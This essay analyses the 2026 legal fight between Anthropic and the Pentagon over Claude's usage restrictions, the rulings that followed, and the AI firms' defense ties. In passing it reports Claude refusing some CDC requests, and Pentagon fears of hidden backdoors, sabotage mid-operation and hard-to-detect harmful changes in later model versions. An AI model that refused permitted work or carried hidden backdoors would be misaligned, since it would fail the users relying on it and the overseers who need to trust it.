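Lin found the emails respectful throughout. On 15 January Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed safeguards in detail and wrote that they were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The offer mattered later because it meant the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude with Anthropic's cooperation.

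Both sides also argued in public in January and February. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on military and police AI in democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### Two opposite threats

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

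He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

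The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. President Trump used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors.

Using the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions would have been more unusual than using it to give the Pentagon's orders priority. The rules for these orders generally let a supplier decline one if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that the company often adjusted its terms for government customers. Even under an order, the model might still have refused some requests because of its training. Hegseth chose the other threat, so no court had to rule on these questions.

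Lin saw the two threats as contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. The threats could both make sense if the Pentagon thought Claude was valuable enough to compel Anthropic to provide it on the Pentagon's terms, but too risky to keep using on Anthropic's. But by Heck's account, Hegseth did not say at the meeting that the models were unsafe, insecure or compromised, so the threats look more like two ways to pressure Anthropic in the negotiation.

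### The refusal and the orders

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that others were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation but "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next day President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

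A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also ordered that no company doing business with the military conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went much further than keeping Claude out of military systems. On its face, it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer calls from airline passengers.

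Agencies, including many with no military role, acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

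### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He added to it in two declarations in the California lawsuit later that month.

He complained mainly that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law does and amounted to an "operational veto". Anthropic answered that the same restrictions had applied throughout the military's use of Claude. During that time, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and signed a $200 million agreement with it. The company said government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

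Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. In his declaration of 24 March, he said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond its usage policy. The offer of exceptions was a concession, but an impractical one, because an officer under attack can't wait for a software supplier to decide.

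The memorandum's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic gave it new data. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the military has it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

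The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain a harmful change that was hard to detect. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it. Some risk remains, because tests can miss a carefully hidden flaw. But the same risk exists with every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software, and the audit was not reported to have found any tampering.

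The government also pointed out that Claude's commercial model had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic's work to fix the problem is good evidence against a charge of sabotage, but it does less to reassure a commander who wants to know whether Claude will refuse something during a war.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, even though their contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted it. His declaration of 17 March describes a comment by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software supplier. Press reports connect the comment to the January raid in Venezuela. The record before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and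 Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Michael's last reason was a loss of trust. He wrote that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that this raised the risk it posed. The government later cited Amodei's leaked memo to staff, which accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. Lin gave the memo little weight because it became public on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination. In response to the other complaints, Anthropic said it had a constitutional right to speak publicly about how the government should use AI.

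### The cost to Anthropic and the work on Mythos

Anthropic told the court that if all the penalties stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

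The larger figures were forecasts of what would happen if military suppliers had to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. On 26 March, Lin suspended the penalties challenged in her court, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin replied that growth after the suspension was little evidence of what the penalties would have done.

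Meanwhile, parts of the government began working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it announced on 7 April that selected organizations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It later gave government partners access and supported some of the security work free for national-security customers. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might collaborate. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

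Lin found this cooperation hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. Her inference is reasonable, though the government could trust a model to look for bugs and still not want it in a targeting system. NASA's use is also consistent with her March order, which had suspended the president's ban. The National Security Agency's use is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon.

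### Two laws with similar wording

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress created the authority in 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010, when it was worried about attacks on military systems through the global supply chain. The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define supply-chain risk differently, and the differences turned out to be important.

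| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
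| Who can use the law | The Pentagon, for national-security systems | Heads of federal agencies, for covered information technology |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it |

Under either law, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law also requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can delay this in urgent cases.

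### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that she issued a permanent injunction and set aside the designation under § 3252. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she had never required the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The easiest part to decide was Hegseth's order forbidding military suppliers any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed such a ban, but asked Lin to assume he hadn't meant it. She declined because he had written that the order took effect immediately and had never withdrawn it.

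On the designation, Lin held that § 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a company that openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives.

The Pentagon had a practical reason for wanting more than its ordinary purchasing powers. The military also used Claude through other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it. Lin answered that Michael never gave this reason in his memorandum, and that existing procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

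She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, without first showing it the evidence or letting it respond. Lin thought a chance to respond would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company".

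Lin's broadest finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin cited Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's statement that the risk grew as Anthropic spoke to the press. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

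Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the other case, agreed that courts should be able to review such decisions. But Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

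That uncertainty was central to the case in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under § 4713 while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The same three judges who later decided the case issued the order, which is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war and called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained".

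The oral argument on 19 May suggested how the court would divide. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried about the unpredictability of AI models, which Rao called "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had overreached.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. Katsas also described a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas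 operation, which left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform.

This reasoning largely avoids the weakness that Lin found in Michael's memorandum. She had focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, which it can't, whereas Katsas was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model beforehand, which do exist. His account of the operation is harder to accept, because Lin's record showed one executive's unexplained question, followed by Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object.

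The exclusion also had to fit the statute. Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with hostile countries and other bad actors, so a supplier could pose a supply-chain risk only if it meant harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority disagreed and was concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a product means only to arrange, operate or control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use means only to decline to allow it.

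The wording gives this interpretation some support. The 2018 law refers to "any person", while the older law refers to an adversary, and it applies "maliciously" to only one of the four acts it lists. But a developer arranges and controls its own model every time it trains one. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers nearly any restriction a developer builds into a product, and most of the remaining limits come from the written findings the agency must make.

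The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and had given it a fair chance to respond. Lin had found that Anthropic learned the factual basis for its § 3252 designation only after it sued. The two rulings concern separate procedures, which may partly explain the difference.

### Was it retaliation?

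The two courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's explanation, which relies heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused the term. The majority accepted that the company's advocacy was protected speech but held that it did not cause the exclusion.

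Lin used the same events to argue the opposite. The Pentagon had also accepted the two restrictions for years, and nobody there called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. She cited a government filing saying that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If so, the company could not have avoided the designation just by signing.

Timing can't settle the question, because Anthropic's refusal on 26 February was also its most prominent public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is better evidence for the majority's view. He told Anthropic what would happen if it rejected the contract term, and he did not demand that the company keep quiet.

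The breadth of the penalties supports Lin. A dispute over a military contract explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from military systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the private business of every military supplier. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713, so it did not have to justify those measures. Most plausibly, the refusal led to the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's public stance made the other penalties so broad.

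| Order | What it prohibited | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial activity between military suppliers and Anthropic | The government conceded it had no statutory basis, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under § 3252, 3 March | Use of Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on Pentagon national-security systems | Lin set it aside |
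| Exclusion under § 4713, 3 March | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, by the department or its contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion. Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this appears to be a mistake, because the passages CCIA quotes from her dissent show she thought the company did not.

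She examined the same words as the majority, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as sabotage. Anthropic had not deceived anyone, because it had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

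Henderson also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" a product. Because she decided the case on the statute, she did not address the question of retaliation.

Her use of the law's history has become part of the case for a rehearing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. Judges disagree about how much weight such statements deserve.

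### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The September opinion had already listed 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting the government.

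The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing. Another appeals court had paused the government's appeal against Lin's March order, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

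### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

If another developer refused to let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could, under Lin's ruling, end the contract and buy from a competitor. It couldn't call the developer an adversary for insisting on a term, or punish it for explaining the refusal to the press. Before barring the developer from future work as a security risk, the Pentagon would normally have to show the company the evidence and let it respond. The developer could still sell to other agencies, and to military suppliers for their civilian business.

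Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that makes the same refusal can lose all its Pentagon work, including any part it plays in another company's product. The Pentagon has to make the written findings and give the company a chance to respond, but it does not have to show that the developer intended harm. The court also said it would be especially deferential to the department's judgments about national security. A developer that sells mainly through Palantir or a cloud company has the most to lose, because the exclusion would also cover those sales.

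The D.C. Circuit's ruling has more practical force for now. The D.C. Circuit is the only court that hears challenges under § 4713, so its interpretation applies to suppliers nationwide, while Lin's interpretation of § 3252 does not bind other judges. The Pentagon can use § 4713, the newer law, instead of § 3252. Heads of other agencies can also use § 4713, but each would have to make a separate finding of a national-security risk.

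The ruling may be most dangerous for developers that back their promises with technical controls. The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and a filter that blocks requests in real time fits the majority's definition of "deny" even more closely. OpenAI says it runs such filters on its classified work. If the Pentagon later decides that a filter is unreasonable, it could cite the Anthropic case as precedent for excluding OpenAI too.

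CCIA warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for technology suppliers in general, since many of them limit what customers can do with their products. A company that caps how many people can log in to its mapping software is also refusing to allow a use. The Pentagon would have trouble showing that national security requires excluding a company over a license limit. It would have an easier time if the limit locked a headquarters out of the software during an operation, and under the majority's reading, the company's ordinary commercial motive would be no defense.

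## Have AI developers become defense contractors?

In the loose sense, a defense contractor is any company with a defense contract, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all became one in 2025 if they weren't already. In the stricter sense, it is a company like Lockheed Martin, whose revenue, products and research depend mainly on military buyers. None of the four AI developers is close to that financially, but their contracts involve them more deeply in military work than an ordinary software sale would.

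The comparison can be broken into six tests.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is revenue mostly military? | No | No | No | No | No, but its owner SpaceX is a large government contractor |
| Does it lack other customers? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does the military pay for most research? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does the military own the results? | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | No sign of it | Terms not public |
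| Does it make products for the military? | Yes, some | Yes, Claude Gov | Little public sign | Yes, soldiers' wearables | Planned |
| Do its people overlap with the armed forces? | Yes | Yes, mainly advisers | Some | Yes | Little public sign |

### Revenue

A contract ceiling of $200 million over two years lets the Pentagon spend at most an average of $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its October filing for a stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that quarter's pace, $100 million is about 0.15 percent of a year's revenue.

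The agreement looked bigger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion, so $100 million a year would have been about 4 percent of its annualized revenue. That is enough to matter to a young company, but it is far less than Lockheed Martin relies on the government.

| Company | Annual revenue | Share from government |
|---|---|---|
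| Lockheed Martin | $71 billion (2024) | About 73 percent from the US government |
| Palantir | $2.9 billion (2024) | About 55 percent from governments |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (pace in June 2025) | At most 1 percent from its CDAO agreement |
| Anthropic | $67 billion (pace in third quarter of 2026) | At most 0.15 percent from its CDAO agreement |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | More than $400 billion (2025) | At most 0.03 percent from its CDAO agreement |

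OpenAI has earned much more since June 2025, so its true percentage is lower. Meta did not receive one of the CDAO awards and gives Llama away. It earns about $200 billion a year, mostly from advertising.

These shares also depend on the Pentagon spending up to the ceiling, and spending records suggest that it has spent far less. HigherGov lists $1,999,998 in obligations to Anthropic, in an entry last modified in August 2025. It lists the same amount for Google and for a company called AIQ Phase. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the xAI business that received the fourth award, since the CDAO announced only four awards and the other three went to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With OpenAI's $1,999,999, the total is about $8 million, or one percent of the $800 million in the headlines.

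OpenAI's largest recorded payment from the military came from US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. In October 2025 the command gave the company a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training", and HigherGov shows the full amount as obligated. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains why hardly anyone had written about it. Other transaction agreements like this one don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public site for federal contracts, and the government has made the database that does list them harder to search anonymously.

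Other payments could be missing too. The records don't show what Palantir or a cloud company pays a developer for military use of its model, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It is also unclear how the Pentagon pays for classified work. OpenAI's agreement expanded to classified networks on 27 February 2026, yet the total in its spending record had risen by only one dollar when the record was last modified a month later. Either the money is recorded elsewhere or OpenAI took on the extra work for almost nothing at first.

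The missing payments would have to be enormous to change the result. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted $7.2 billion in obligations under new federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of those contracts' potential value. If all $7.2 billion had gone to Anthropic, it would have equaled about 11 percent of the company's annual revenue at its latest pace. The count misses contracts whose descriptions don't mention AI, but it includes a lot of work unrelated to frontier models.

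xAI is harder to judge because it now belongs to SpaceX, which launches military and spy satellites as well as NASA's astronauts. In February 2025 the Washington Post put the government contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits of Elon Musk's companies at $38 billion or more. That total mixes purchases with other kinds of support and covers many years, so it can't be turned into a military share of SpaceX's annual revenue. Much of SpaceX's income comes from Starlink, its satellite internet service, which sells mostly to civilians. Still, SpaceX has built rockets and satellites around government needs for two decades, and xAI is the only one of the five developers whose owner has that kind of history.

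### Other customers

An American fighter-jet maker has few buyers besides the U.S. government and the foreign governments that Washington approves, but an AI developer can sell the same model to a bank, a hospital and a software company. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. That is more than 20 times what the Pentagon could have spent in nine months if it had spent evenly up to the ceiling. Losing commercial customers would hurt Anthropic most, especially the cloud firms that resell Claude and also compete with it.

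Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's business in March, though Judge Lin's order suspending the wider penalties prevented much of the threatened damage. A company like Lockheed Martin could not continue in anything like its present form without the Pentagon as a customer.

The low prices developers charge the government also suggest they don't need its money yet. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents, while Meta charged nothing. In September 2026 OpenAI offered US governments free licenses, which normally cost $15 a month, and half-price usage.

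A developer that offers the government low prices may be giving up revenue now to become difficult to replace later. According to the GSA, the discounted agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. Those employees will build habits and software around the models, and the discounts are temporary.

### Who pays for research and owns the results

The Pentagon usually pays most of the cost of developing a new fighter jet, because no company would spend tens of billions of dollars on a plane that only governments may buy. AI developers fund their research with private money. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Google and Meta pay for much of their research with advertising revenue.

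The Department of War took the $2 million for each CDAO award from its research and development budget, so in a narrow sense it was paying for research, but that sum would cover little of the cost of a frontier model. The records also list the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, which let officials check what a traditional contractor spends and charges. They record significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor, the legal category for firms that haven't recently done Pentagon work under the full version of those standards. The government therefore classifies the developers differently from Lockheed Martin in its records.

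In 1960 the Pentagon supplied 80 percent of federal spending on research and development, according to *US Big Tech and the US Government*, a study by the British think tank Common Wealth. That funding let the government steer the research. Now private investors choose what to build, and the Pentagon mostly asks for changes afterward.

The least documented part of the comparison is who owns those changes. Under the usual defense rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development, so a supplier keeps the strongest rights over technology it developed with its own money. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate ownership instead, and the government has released nothing that shows what they agreed. The developers almost certainly own their general models, but it is less clear who owns a version trained on Pentagon data or a test set that officers and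 engineers wrote together.

Legal ownership of a model may also matter less than the ability to make the next version. The Pentagon can keep using a model it already has, but only the developer can train its successor.

### Products made for the military

The evidence here weakens any claim by the developers to be ordinary software companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the strongest evidence, more than 400 pages of contract documents that journalists obtained by suing the government. All four CDAO agreements called for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Later versions added more products, but the government redacted their descriptions.

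OpenAI has gone furthest in adapting its models. One contract document provided for testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was a draft and that it had rejected this wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

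OpenAI may well be right about the draft, but the heading about refining Mission Models also appears in the 27 February version, with the text beneath it blacked out. The dispute is therefore about how rarely these models should refuse requests, and much less about whether OpenAI agreed to work on models for national security. Its partnership with Anduril on drone defense also suggests that the company was willing to do such work.

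Claude Gov is a variant of Anthropic's general models, not a separate line of research. Similarly, Ford sells police departments a modified version of one of its SUVs, but few people consider Ford a police contractor.

**Meta** comes closest to making a new military product, since the wearables it is developing with Anduril are for soldiers. But the two companies said they had paid for the project with private capital, in the hope of selling the result. Meta therefore meets the product test in one part of its business, but not the research test.

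Google offered the CDAO mostly things it already sells. xAI planned custom national-security models, but there is little public evidence of what it has delivered. The heavy redactions make it hard to rank the two companies with confidence.

### People who move between the two

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after stepping down as head of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. The following year, Cyber Command signed its training agreement with OpenAI. Poulson asked the company what it had done about a possible conflict of interest and got no reply. According to the spending record, the award was openly competed, and no evidence suggests that Nakasone had any part in it. Still, an official who once worked for him might have found it easier to trust OpenAI.

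In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. The essay *Big tech, military power, and the new digital-industrial complex* (2026) treats the unit as a sign that platform executives are becoming part of the military. The Army has long given direct commissions to doctors and lawyers who keep their civilian jobs. Unlike a reservist surgeon, whose hospital seldom bids to supply Army systems, these officers advised the Army on adopting the kind of technology their companies sell.

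Anthropic set up a national-security advisory council in August 2025. Its members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary who had spent three decades at Boeing, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. A trust can elect most of the company's board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists national security among the trustees' fields of expertise. Neither the council nor the trust protected the company when it refused the Pentagon's terms six months after forming the council.

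Google had an even closer tie to the military at the time of Project Maven. Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's executive chairman until early 2018, also chaired the Pentagon's advisory board on innovation. Google still left the project after its employees objected.

Former officials on a board are weak evidence in any case. Amazon, whose business is mostly civilian, appointed Keith Alexander, another former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2020. The daily work of ordinary staff is better evidence. OpenAI's February agreement allows the military to place company engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations abroad. Defense firms' technicians also often work beside the units that use their equipment.

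The agreements also allowed all four companies to receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they would take part in simulated crises and predict the dangers of their next models. They would also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, which customers don't usually ask software suppliers to do. Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI as well.

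### A new military-industrial complex?

President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the influence of a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and the companies that arm them both push for more military spending. In *Blurring Boundaries*, the Italian economists Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio (2025) argue that large technology companies now belong to something similar. They trace this relationship to the military research that helped create digital technology, the companies' control of infrastructure the state needs, and their role as their government's "eyes and ears" at home and abroad. They also document the companies' growing importance to the Pentagon.

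Their case rests mostly on the contracts and the exchange of people. A company that hears the Pentagon's plans, comments on its strategy and supplies its tools is well placed to shape what the Pentagon will want next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a related objection to the risk forecasts in these agreements. She said companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. She has a point. The Pentagon should ask developers how their models fail, but it would be a problem if it had nobody else to ask.

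The economists' theory fits some companies better than others. *Big Tech and the US Digital-Military-Industrial Complex* (Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio, 2025) covers Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. OpenAI and Anthropic figure in it mainly through the cloud services they run on. In lecture slides, Guarascio makes the stronger claim that military spending is once again a key driver of profits. That may be true of Palantir, but it is not true of a developer that gets a fraction of one percent of its revenue from its best-known Pentagon agreement.

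Those figures are the best evidence for the view that the military is just another customer. When the CDAO made its July 2025 awards, Breaking Defense described them as money for widely available commercial technology rather than custom research by dedicated defense firms. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* quotes Doug Matty, who then led the CDAO, on using "commercially available solutions".

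Their other customers and privately funded research also support the view that the developers are ordinary vendors. But this view explains much less well why they would need classified briefings, engineers at combatant commands and special versions of their models. It also depends on the payments being small now, and they could grow quickly if a prototype leads to production work.

The state may instead be becoming dependent on the developers. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This means the Pentagon threatened to cut off its only supplier for those systems shortly before a war, then gave itself six months to replace it. Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic connect this sort of dependence to the private sector's growing influence over research and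 the dominance of a few companies in cloud computing and AI in *Technological Sovereignity, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex*.

The research test supports this position best. An agency that neither pays to develop a technology nor knows how to make it has to take what the market offers. The revenue test also supports it, because a supplier that earns almost nothing from the Pentagon can turn down its contracts. Coveri and colleagues describe the dependence as mutual, but judged on money alone, the Pentagon needs its suppliers more than they need it.

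The agreements of May 2026 have reduced the Pentagon's reliance on any single developer. If Google raises its prices or OpenAI's filters block too much, officials can switch to another company on the same network, at least once they have moved their data and retrained their staff. They still have no model of their own to use instead. Training a competitive one would take more computing power than the Pentagon has ever bought, and most of the few hundred people who know how to do it work for the companies it would be trying to replace.

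## What leverage do the government and the developers have outside the contracts?

A developer that loses all its military work can still need the US government's cooperation to release its best models. In 2026 the government influenced releases and research mostly through requests with no clear legal force, but it also issued one binding order against Anthropic. Developers can turn to other customers, the courts and the public, or refuse particular projects. These options help them more against a formal order than against a request.

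| Government action in 2026 | Legal basis | Did it bind the developer? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on access before release, 2 June | Presidential order with no statute requiring developers to take part | No | OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch |
| Export controls on two Claude models, 12 June | National-security export controls | Yes | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone until 1 July |
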